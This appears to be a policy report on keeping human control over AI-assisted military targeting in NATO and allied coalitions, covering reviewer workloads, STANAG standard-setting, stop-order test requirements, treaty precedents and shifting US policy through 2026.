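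Some reviews may already have taken less than 90 seconds. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli personnel using a system called Lavender approved its suggested targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the figures and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even without AI, a person's approval doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Kreps recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread ambiguous signals and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians, although the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed.

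According to Kreps, NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Sicily have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules. Kreps proposes a common scale, on which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would need human review and a low one would need more intelligence. This would stop two teams from treating the same alert differently. It would also turn the software's confidence score into permission to fire, so allies would first have to check the scale against the local base rate.

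A government can better protect its review rule by limiting how many nominations each reviewer receives. If policy requires ten minutes per review, the ministry can set the software to send each reviewer no more than six nominations an hour, and publish the staffing this requires. It can also record how long reviews take. If the median falls from ten minutes to four during an operation, the rule has changed in practice, and a senior official has to explain why.

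A reviewer can spend the full ten minutes looking at the same misleading picture, so time alone doesn't guarantee a good check. The Cove article suggests that the legal officer first ask whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without the AI's help. The officer would then ask where the data came from, whether the model has changed recently, and whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the partner's standard. The article also suggests a second approver for some partner-supplied recommendations. These steps take time, so the ministry has to test them at realistic speed before an operation.

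### Caveats that software can track

Lin-Greenberg warned in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI would leave allies less time to negotiate. In one example, allies receive intelligence that a rival is about to move mobile missile launchers out of its bases. The governments may disagree about how to respond, but the launchers will be much harder to find once they disperse, so a long debate amounts to a decision not to strike. A country acting alone has just as little time, but it doesn't have to persuade any allies.

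CSET expects software to help coalitions with some of this. A decision support system could replace the spreadsheets of national caveats and check each caveat as it matches forces to targets. If 12 countries each have ten caveats, a planner who spends 15 seconds on each line needs half an hour to find out who may attack one target. Software can do this almost instantly, without the fatigue that leads people to skip lines.

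Lin-Greenberg and CSET describe different delays. Software can quickly find what allies have already decided, but allies still need time to decide something new. If a launcher parks next to a hospital and no caveat covers the case, the planner has to call allied capitals. Kunertova therefore wants NATO to agree on escalation thresholds and delegate command authority in advance for cases where time is short. That would save hours, but governments would be consenting to strikes they had not reviewed. Japan couldn't delegate much because it would still need a cabinet decision.

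Software also handles some caveats far better than others. "No attacks within 500 metres of a school" is easy to program if the map shows the school. "Context-appropriate human involvement" is hard to program, so the planning screen might list British aircraft as available with no restriction on how quickly their crews accept a target. A ministry that wants its human-control rule to apply in a shared system has to translate it into conditions the system can check, such as two named reviewers for every partner-supplied target.

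### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. By 11 March they had struck 5,500. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that day that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*.

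A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have been reviewed for longer, because several people can work at once and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. A ten-minute check of all 1,000 would take 167 hours of work, or seven reviewers on duty at all times. A force that plans its staffing could therefore follow a rule requiring careful review at that rate.

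Checking targets gets harder as the software improves. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Spending ten minutes checking each of those 5,000 targets would require 35 reviewers on duty at all times. Manson also said that the ability to verify targets was quietly eroding. Smaller staffs may be part of the reason. CSET reports that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, and a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

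The strike that has caused most concern killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause is still in dispute.

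The possible causes call for different remedies. If the database still listed the school as a military building, a longer review would have helped only if the reviewer had checked a newer source. If officers ignored warnings, the problem was who had the authority to halt the strike. If they trusted the software too much, more time and better training might have saved the children. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that a person's approval may not be enough when AI leaves so little time to intervene. The Minab strike fits that warning, but we can't confirm that it is an example until the Pentagon explains what the reviewers saw and how long they had.

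Allies mostly stayed out of the campaign. Britain, France and Germany declared at the outset that they had not taken part in the strikes. Britain then let American forces use its bases for limited, defensive strikes on Iranian missile sites, while Spain refused to let them use its bases at Rota and Morón for the attacks. Lin-Greenberg suggested in 2020 that host governments might object to AI-enabled weapons on their territory, but these governments objected to the war itself rather than to the software.

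Britain's condition is a national caveat on a base, and it is harder to apply than a ban. A launcher ready to fire clearly qualifies as a defensive target, but a headquarters that directs launchers is arguable, and a factory that makes them is more so. Software that assigns targets to aircraft across a whole theatre needs data on which aircraft took off from British bases and which targets Britain would accept. Someone in the American command has to decide borderline cases quickly enough to keep up with the campaign, unless Britain has an officer there who can refuse them.

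*AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper by the American think tank IAPS, warns that weak safeguards on this software also put allied forces at risk. A government that lends a base or supplies images could make access depend on receiving the records of strikes that used its help, including any investigation into civilian deaths. An ally without such a clause has to wait for the Pentagon to release this information, as the public has had to do over Minab.

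## Writing a shared safety standard and getting it applied

A condition on the use of one air base binds only the governments that agreed to it. When NATO members want a rule that all 32 can apply, they normally write a standardization agreement (STANAG), as they have for data labels and ammunition. A STANAG could also contain a safety rule for AI, such as a common way to stop a faulty system.

### From proposal to publication

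NATO's (2022) directive on standards divides the work into seven phases. Any interested party can make a proposal. Suppose Denmark wants every system that sends target nominations to allies to obey a common order to stop. Its proposal must explain the need, the effect on interoperability, a possible solution and the urgency. Staff of the responsible NATO committee then ask the allies whether they agree on the need and can spare people for the work. If not, the proposal ends. A request that comes from a summit or the defence planning process skips this question because the allies have already endorsed it.

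The committee then approves a task, picks a working group and a "custodian" to lead the drafting, and decides how much support the standard needs before publication. The working group has to look first for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it can modify, then for a civilian body willing to write one jointly. It writes a new standard only if it finds none of these.

NATO uses STANAGs only for standards that improve interoperability. Other equipment standards go into standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which nobody has to apply. A safety rule that target recognition software must be accurate could easily end up as a recommendation. A rule on the format of a stop order is more likely to qualify for a STANAG, because one ally's system can't carry out another's order without a common format. So is a rule on the test record that accompanies a detection. Denmark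 should therefore focus its proposal on the information allies exchange.

Members study the final draft of a standard before choosing one of six possible replies. *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (Myriounis, 2018) describes how Greece does this. Officials first ask whether Greece has the capability concerned, and if it doesn't, they reply "not participating". Otherwise, they check the interoperability requirement and work out the effects on doctrine, training, equipment, budgets, law and intellectual property.

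| Reply | What the member promises | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | To apply the standard by a stated date | Counts in favour |
| The same, with reservations | To apply it by a stated date, except for listed parts | Counts in favour |
| Ratifying, future implementation | To apply it, with no date | Counts in favour |
| The same, with reservations | To apply it, except for listed parts, with no date | Counts in favour |
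| Not ratifying | Nothing | None, unless the member also objects, which stops the process |
| Not participating | Nothing | None |

A country that ratifies a standard with reservations still counts towards the number needed to publish it, so NATO could publish the stop-order standard even if half its members had exempted themselves from the time limit. An official who cares about one clause has to win the argument over it in the working group, and should read the reservations before relying on the published standard.

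If the draft has enough support and nobody objects, NATO's standardization office gives members ten working days to raise a problem and then publishes the standard. Members apply it by changing manuals, technical specifications or contracts, and report their progress to NATO. Committees can "encourage" a member that falls behind. A standard has more force if a capability target also refers to it, because the other allies then review the member's progress every two years.

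NATO's own bodies don't ratify STANAGs, but the directive requires them to implement the relevant ones. So even if some members never ratified a stop-order standard, it could still apply to NATO's Maven.

### How long it takes, and how many members comply

The directive sets no standard time for ratification, and the committee chooses a deadline for each draft. If a draft fails to win enough support and the committee does nothing for six months, the standardization office sends a warning. After six more months, the office withdraws the draft. In urgent cases, a fast track allows publication if nobody objects by a set date. The fast track still requires consensus, and the committee has to review the published standard within two years. Other standards need a review at least every five years.

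techUK's *The 18-Month Train* (2026), a guest article by a participant who has since moved from government to industry, describes the first NATO standard for military 5G networks. Members ratified the standard, STANAG 5665, in February 2026, two years after the project began. The article contrasts this with the "20-year cycles" of the past. The group had a head start because it adapted specifications that the mobile phone industry had already written. A standard for stopping AI-assisted targeting would probably have much less existing work to adapt.

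Even a standard written in two years may come too late. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan*, which leaders endorsed in 2025, aims for members to adopt new technology generally within 24 months, so an army that met this aim could have a product in service before its standard came out. Major General Dominique Luzeaux, who leads on digital transformation at Allied Command Transformation, admitted in June 2026 that NATO was known for having "too many" standards that took too long to implement. According to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (2026), he said that the new policy was to take civilian standards and "adopt them, not adapt them". The 2022 directive already gave preference to outside standards, so the new policy changes the emphasis more than the rules.

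NATO records each member's replies in a database, but it doesn't appear to publish an overall ratification rate. Artillery gives some idea of the problem. In 2024 ThePrint reported that 14 of NATO's 32 members had reserved the right to deviate from the standard for artillery ammunition. All 155 mm howitzers can still fire the different shells, but the crew has to enter each shell's specification. Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo* reports that the United States, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a separate agreement in 2009 to make their 155 mm guns and ammunition as interchangeable as possible. In July 2026 NATO announced another project, which will set the parameters for a fully interchangeable round.

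Ammunition also provides a precedent for safety testing. NATO's *Standardization* lists "safety rules and tests to make ammunition interchangeable" among the subjects of STANAGs. Gunners need to know that an ally's shells won't explode in the barrel, so safety testing is part of interoperability. However, European Security & Defence describes a survey that found the main obstacle to sharing ammunition was procedural rather than technical. Most members had ratified the standards, but national policies often stopped one army from using another's rounds. Similarly, members could ratify an AI test and still refuse to accept each other's results.

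### What NATO has for AI

NATO's defence ministers adopted six Principles of Responsible Use with the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. NATO worded them broadly enough for every member to accept, so testers still have many details to settle.

| Principle | What it asks | What a tester still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI follows national and international law | Whose reading of the law applies in a joint operation |
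| Responsibility and accountability | People use judgement and care, and responsibility is clear | Who is responsible when several countries contribute |
| Explainability and traceability | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Who has to understand it, and how well |
| Reliability | AI has well-defined uses, with testing throughout its life | What error rate is acceptable |
| Governability | People can detect unintended effects and disengage or switch off the system | Who can do so, and how quickly |
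| Bias mitigation | Developers and users try to minimise unintended bias | Which places or groups to compare |

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 is firmer about testing than the 2021 version. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that in 2021 national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions, while the 2024 text says that an alliance-wide testing system "will utilize" the centres affiliated with DIANA. NATO also wants allied facilities to be able to determine whether an AI system is safe and follows the principles. But NATO gave adoption a stronger mechanism than it gave safety. It seeks "measurable steps" to integrate AI through the defence planning process and its regular reviews. For responsible use, it seeks a "growing range" of standards, templates and reviews, without a number or a date.

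The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which ministers established in October 2022, was given the job of making the principles practical. Each NATO member country nominates one person from government, academia, business or civil society. One of the board's main tasks was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year.

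NATO planned the standard as a "process standard", which covers how a team works, for example whether it has documented its data and put someone in charge of risk. Such a standard can apply to both a translation tool and a targeting system, but a commander can't use it to judge whether software that finds 90 per cent of launchers is good enough. NATO's own staff would have to comply with the standard "once issued", while members could choose whether to use it. The board also had to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

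There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. Five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, described the board's task without mentioning a completed standard. The strategy published in July 2024 doesn't refer to the standard by name. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, still calls the board the focal point for responsible AI, but its timeline includes only the start of work on the standard, not its completion. The board may have finished the standard for internal use, merged it into other guidance or dropped it. An official can find out by asking the person their country nominated to the board.

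It is also unclear whether anyone has checked Maven against the principles. The board's founding document requires the owners of NATO's AI projects to assess themselves periodically, so the Maven team at SHAPE should have done so. NATO's public descriptions of the board do not name any system that has been assessed this way. An official could ask SHAPE for the latest self-assessment, its date and the model versions it covers. Even a thorough self-assessment would not be independent, and a member that buys its own copy of Maven has no duty to repeat it.

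NATO's recent initiatives put more weight on speed. At the Ankara summit, NATO published a package in which members agreed to use faster procurement procedures and to aim for a larger share of new technological products in their forces. The package doesn't mention the principles. Another Ankara initiative may be a better place to introduce a safety test. Members plan to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years, partly through a NATO marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible and available for purchase". Suppliers will want to be listed, so the conditions for listing could include a test of how well an operator can stop the system. NATO also began testing uncrewed systems at a range in Latvia in March 2026.

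### Turning governability into a requirement

Governability is the easiest of the principles to turn into a pass-or-fail test, because an operator either can stop a system or can't. In the coalition headquarters described earlier, with 80 nominations an hour and reviews as short as 90 seconds, a faulty model update might cause the software to label farm vehicles as launchers. A testable version of the principle might look like this.

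| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What stops? | The faulty model sends no new nominations, and its pending ones disappear from every ally's screen. The map and friendly positions stay on. |
| Who can stop it? | A duty officer from each country, for that country's forces; the coalition commander, for everyone |
| How fast? | Within 30 seconds of the order, on every connected system |
| How does the owner show it? | With 59 unannounced drills in a row without a failure, some of them with jammed links, and again after each major update |

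The order has to cover pending nominations because copies may already be in a French or Polish system. Each nomination therefore needs an identifier and the version of the model that made it, so that every system can find and delete the right copies. The map has to stay on because troops who can't see where friendly units are may fire on them. An officer who fears losing the whole system will also hesitate to press the button.

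The time limit is based on how quickly reviewers work. If the stop takes effect within 30 seconds and every approval takes at least 90, nobody can approve a nomination that arrives after the order. If the stop took ten minutes, about 13 more nominations would arrive, and 11 of them would come early enough for a fast reviewer to approve.

After 59 drills without a failure, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that the stop fails less than one time in 20. A stop that failed one time in 20 would have just under a 5 per cent chance of working 59 times in a row (0.95 to the power of 59). If the stop fails once, the owner needs 93 drills in total for the same confidence. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100, the owner needs 299 drills without a failure, which may be justified for a system that controls weapons directly.

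None of this helps until someone notices the fault. If the staff take 20 minutes to realise that the software has mistaken tractors for launchers, it will have made about 27 nominations before anyone gives the order to switch it off. Some drills should therefore begin with a planted error and be timed from when it appears. The principle supports such drills, since it covers detecting unintended effects as well as switching systems off.

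If the software stops whenever it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy can shut it down by jamming the link, but if it keeps running, nobody can stop it remotely. For software that nominates targets to people, stopping is usually the safer default, because the staff can go back to slower methods. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles should keep working when the ship loses its link, and should have a stop button on board. A single time limit and default for all military AI would be wrong for many systems, so the standard needs a separate annex for each use.

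The AUKUS partners could include the same requirement in their autonomy baseline without waiting for NATO, since only three governments need to agree.

### What a test does to adoption

A safety test adds a cost, t, to the adoption condition from earlier, so a state joins a shared system when

s + k·m > c + t

The small state in the earlier example had s = 4, c = 10 and k = 12, so it joined once more than half of allied forces used the system. If the test costs t = 3, the threshold rises to (10 + 3 − 4)/12, or three quarters. When 60 per cent of allied forces use the system, the state's total benefit is 11.2, which is less than its total cost of 13, so it would no longer join.

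Above three quarters, the test spreads along with the software. A state must pass the test to connect, and each state that passes gives the remaining states more reason to do the same, so nobody has to persuade them that testing is valuable in itself. NATO already relies in the same way on states' wish to connect for security accreditation.

The cost of a safety test can prevent adoption from starting. In the earlier example with four groups of countries, each group's total benefit was 11 when its turn came, against a cost of 10. A test costing t = 3 raises the cost to 13, so group A, which would have bought the system for its own reasons, no longer does. Groups B, C and D then have no earlier adopter to follow, so nobody adopts the system or the test. If the test cost less than 1, all four groups would still adopt.

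There are several ways to bring the cost down:

- **Share the test.** If the four groups accept one common test and split the bill, each pays 0.75, and all of them join. Group A can't be sure that the others will follow, so the alliance has to agree on the funding before anyone buys.
- **Introduce it later.** Installation and training are mostly one-off costs. If keeping the software costs 7 instead of 10, adding the test brings the cost to 10, which is still below 11, and all the groups stay. In the meantime, though, they use untested software.
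- **Make it useful.** A test that measures the false-alarm rate on a member's own territory has some value to that member. If the results are worth 2, the net cost is only 1, and the small state's threshold falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

A large member can undo all of this by letting others connect to its network without a test. Suppose that member has 60 per cent of the forces. The small state gains 11.2 from joining its network at a cost of 10, so it joins. If the remaining allies require testing, their network gives the small state only 4 + 12 × 0.4, or 8.8, at a cost of 13. The test remains in use only if the large member requires it too, or if the others have enough forces to make their own network attractive.

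These figures are invented to illustrate how the incentives work, and they don't indicate the size of those incentives. Nobody has published an estimate of t for a real military AI system, and t probably varies a lot. A ministry can get a first estimate by asking testers what the 59 drills would cost.

### The cluster munitions convention

Alliances have already had to run joint operations when some members accept a rule and others reject it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Many NATO members joined it, but the United States did not. Article 1, in the text published by the UK government, also forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do what the treaty prohibits. A British officer who helped plan an American strike with cluster munitions might therefore have broken the law.

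According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, several negotiating countries worried that broad bans would damage their military cooperation with states outside the treaty. The United States also had concerns about the negotiations, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interoperability (Article 21)* (2011) counted 57 leaked American diplomatic cables about them, from 24 locations. These concerns led to Article 21, whose third paragraph lets parties join military operations with non-parties that might use the weapons.

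Campaigners and some governments have disagreed ever since about how much this paragraph allows. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues that the paragraph permits joint operations but leaves the ban on assistance intact. The ICRC points out that Article 21 has to be read as a whole, because it also obliges parties to encourage their allies to join the convention and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that most parties agreed on a strict reading of the prohibited acts, but a small number did not.

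Article 21 was written to protect soldiers in joint operations, but some of that minority used it to weaken the rule by limiting what diplomats could criticise. Before a review conference in 2021, a few parties opposed a declaration condemning all use of cluster munitions. They argued that it was incompatible with their right to operate with non-parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

Without the exception, though, the convention might have had fewer NATO members. Finabel (2023), a paper from a European organisation that promotes interoperability between armies, describes the clause as necessary for the alliance. In terms of the adoption condition, Article 21 lowered t, so more countries joined a weaker rule. It didn't change the policy of the leading ally, the United States, which began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 despite its allies' duty to discourage their use.

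The vague wording has also left the soldiers it was meant to protect unsure of their legal position. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* records that in June 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government was sure that Article 21 would withstand a legal challenge. The member cited a 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, which concluded that the ban on assistance applies at all times.

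Some members will ratify an AI standard and others won't, so it will need its own Article 21. That article should list the permitted and forbidden acts instead of just referring to "cooperation". For example, a member that applies the stop-order standard could share its map with any ally, but could not let its aircraft receive nominations from a system that failed the drills. The drafters would also have to decide whether that member may send images to such a system. Sending them is the closest equivalent to assisting with a banned weapon.

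Software could make a vague clause weaker. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids a party from expressly requesting cluster munitions when it alone controls the choice of weapon. In a headquarters where software matches targets to weapons, an officer may approve a strike without requesting a particular weapon.

### The landmine treaty

Restraint can spread widely through an alliance without its leading member. At the beginning of 2025, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Unlike the cluster munitions convention, the treaty has no article on joint operations with non-parties, but Britain and Canada declared when they joined that merely taking part in such operations would not count as the assistance it prohibits.

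The alliance probably doesn't deserve much credit for this. An army can work with allies that haven't given up mines, so k was close to zero. Governments joined because of public campaigns and because they thought they could do without the weapon. The alliance didn't prevent them from joining, but it also gave them no particular reason to stay.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the increased military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland announced two weeks later that it would do the same, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. These departures look like the adoption process in reverse, with each one making the next easier, but a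 shared fear of Russia would explain the timing just as well.

A similar threat could lead members to abandon an AI standard. In peacetime, a test that delays a new system by three months is a nuisance, but a government that expects an attack will see the delay as a danger. Members need to agree in advance on a shorter test for emergencies, perhaps the stop drills alone. Otherwise, the first government under pressure will drop the test entirely.

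NATO has had more success with rules that protect the users of a weapon or system. A gun crew wants its ally's shells to be safe, and one leaky network can expose every member's secrets. The weapons treaties mainly protect civilians, often in other countries, so a government that breaks the rules doesn't bear most of the harm. AI can cause both kinds of harm, because software can endanger the allies who use it by mistaking friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or kill people outside the alliance by mistaking a school for a barracks. Members will probably accept a test for the first kind of error more readily than one for the second. Drafters who want both should combine them in one test that includes civilian vehicles and buildings in its images, so that a member can't pass one part without attempting the other.

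Members could still enter reservations on the civilian part, and they can leave a STANAG more easily than a treaty. Both weapons treaties require six months' notice, and a country at war when the notice runs out has to stay until the war ends. A member can change its reply to a STANAG at any time. NATO can discourage members from leaving by having the body that runs its classified network connect only systems that have passed a test. A member that dropped the test would then lose the connection, although in a war the network's commanders would have strong reasons to let it back in.

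## Keeping shared rules when the leading ally changes policy

A shared AI test is far more likely to last if the United States applies it too, because most allies want to connect to American forces above all others. Until 2025 they had good reason to expect that it would. American diplomats were promoting rules for military AI around the world, and European governments assumed in their planning that American systems would follow them.

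### What allies expected of Washington

In February 2023 the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 governments later endorsed it, including Australia, Japan and most of NATO. It recommends legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, testing throughout a system's life, training for users, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration isn't legally binding and nobody inspects the endorsers, but it gave smaller allies a US text to cite in negotiations with the United States.

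According to ICDS, NATO's agreement on responsible AI depended on American leadership, and European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow the agreed principles. That assumption is harmless while buyer and seller share a policy, but once their policies differ, the buyer can rely only on the contract.

The declaration's current standing is unclear. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe helping other countries build expertise as work "previously done" under it, and suggest that another forum could take over some of this work. This suggests that activity has lapsed, which is different from a formal withdrawal. Before citing the declaration to an American counterpart, an official should ask the State Department whether the United States still endorses it and when the endorsing governments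 last met.

### The American case for speed

The change of tone was already clear in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which argues that American forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead militarily. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* points out that the plan calls for systems to remain "secure and reliable" but defines neither word. The plan also proposes a virtual proving ground for defence AI, so Washington wasn't giving up on testing, but allies can't tell from the plan what a system must do to pass.

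The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directed the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't always do what people intend. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 calls for faster military adoption of frontier models and for protecting them from Chinese influence. ICDS, a European think tank, interprets the general direction of US policy as a sign that Washington has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons still applies until the revised version appears.

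There is a reasonable argument for speed. If Chinese staffs could plan a strike in minutes while American staffs needed hours, people would die because of the delay, and those deaths would not appear in any test report. European governments have also been slower to decide what they want military AI for. The German Marshall Fund notes that the EU strategies it compared with the American plan lack specific recommendations on AI in defence.

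The weak point for allies is that they bear risks they did not choose. If the Pentagon accepts imperfect AI for its own forces, a Dutch or Polish unit working from the same target list is exposed to the same mistakes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Gupta reports that the company had tried to rule out the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. The directive ended the government's contracts with Anthropic, and OpenAI stepped in within hours.

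Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order. The appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a parallel challenge, refused to suspend the designation while that case continued. By June the company was talking to the White House again, and reports suggested that its rules for classified military use would differ from those for its ordinary products. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks.

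A government can reasonably object to a company deciding what its armed forces may do, as Ukraine could when Elon Musk decided where Starlink would work. But Anthropic also had a case, because its limit on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than US policy, which allows them with senior approval. Removing the limit took away a safeguard that the law didn't provide.

The dispute shows allies that a supplier's own usage policy is a poor substitute for a contract term, because the supplier's home government can press the supplier to change the policy. Gupta adds that Anthropic could at least go to an American court, whereas a foreign military customer has no comparable standing. The dispute also shows that a political decision in Washington can change the model inside a shared system. If the US government bars a model, the system's supplier has to replace it, and the allies' test results for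 the old model no longer apply.

### The summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in 2024, and Spain the third, in A Coruña in February 2026. About 60 countries endorsed the outcome of each of the first two. Horowitz and Kahn count only 35 endorsements at A Coruña itself, none of them from the United States or China. Both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to South Korea.

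Gupta overstates the fall by taking these numbers as proof that the process lost half its participants in a year. Governments kept signing after the summit, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 endorsers, about a quarter fewer than before. They include Australia, Japan and 24 of NATO's 32 members.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) is not enforceable, but parts of it are specific enough to copy into a contract. It recommends that governments write testing into procurement and tie each system to the "defined use cases" for which it has been tested. A system tested on recognising launchers in a desert would then need a new test before an army used it in snow. The text also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. It is vaguer on human control, where it recommends that decision support systems "support,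 not replace" human judgement and makes the degree of human involvement depend on several factors, including fatigue. Fatigue would be an obvious concern for people reviewing a queue of targets at night, but the text sets no limit on their hours or workload.

### The Geneva talks

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The United States opposed a binding treaty there before the current administration took office. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, Japan and the United States were among the countries that blocked progress towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The American attitude to voluntary rules seems to have changed. In 2023 the United States was writing them. In November 2026 it still told delegates in Geneva that it preferred voluntary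 norms to a treaty, but it had not endorsed the voluntary text from A Coruña nine months earlier.

Most countries were moving the other way. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition's *Will states take the next step in 2026?* records that Hungary and three other states joined them that November. The experts agreed on a text in September 2026.

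Votes in the UN General Assembly are less clear-cut. In 2024 it adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). Opposition doubled, but the number of countries that opposed or abstained fell from 18 to 13.

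The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, on the conference. Russia blocked the opening session over the EU's right to speak, so delegates never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. After talks through the night, delegates told the group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for negotiations on "clear prohibitions and restrictions", but according to Rauf, Russia insisted on leaving out "prohibitions and restrictions".

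Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will not decide whether the text should be binding until the experts have finished it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty. Since the experts also need consensus, the United States or Russia could block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

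The table shows where alliance members stood. The last column draws on events between 2021 and 2026, because a consensus decision hides individual positions.

| Country | A Coruña text | Rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not endorsed | Preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, November 2026 |
| Belgium | Endorsed | Sought a binding protocol, November 2026 |
| Norway | Endorsed | Helped to lead the push for negotiations, September 2026 |
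| Hungary | Endorsed | Said it was ready to negotiate, November 2025 |
| Türkiye | Endorsed | Abstained in a UN committee vote, 2023 |
| Albania, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | Endorsed | No common position |
| Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia | Not endorsed | No common position |
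| Australia | Endorsed | Voted for the UN resolution, 2024 |
| Japan | Endorsed | Helped to block binding rules, 2021 |

Norway's entry relies on a quote from Lex International, which funds policy work, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Türkiye's entry comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, which doesn't list the United States among the countries that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained.

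Poland and the three Baltic states, four of the five countries that left the mine treaty, are missing from the A Coruña list. They may be wary of limits on weapons they might need against Russia, or reluctant to differ from Washington in public. Neither reason explains why Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia are also missing, and some governments may just not have got round to signing.

Frustrated states could also write a treaty outside the convention, as Norway did for cluster munitions, starting with talks in Oslo in 2007. Rauf thinks that the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly willing to leave the convention if it stays blocked. The United States probably would not join such a treaty, but Belgium and Norway probably would. Their officers would then have to work beside an ally that uses a weapon they have banned, which is the problem Article 21 of the cluster munitions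 treaty tried to solve. Allied lawyers could start drafting a clause on joint operations now, whatever happens in Geneva.

### What other allies can do

An ally that wants to keep a rule after Washington drops it has several options. They differ in what gives them force and how much they disrupt joint work.

| Remedy | Example | Leverage | Cost to interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier announces every change of model | The price, until the ministry signs | Low, if national tests are quick |
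| Rules on common funding | The European Defence Fund's condition on human control | Companies want the money | Low for the funded system |
| A European or middle-power standard | A common test based on the A Coruña text | The number of buyers who require it | Moderate, if US forces use another standard |
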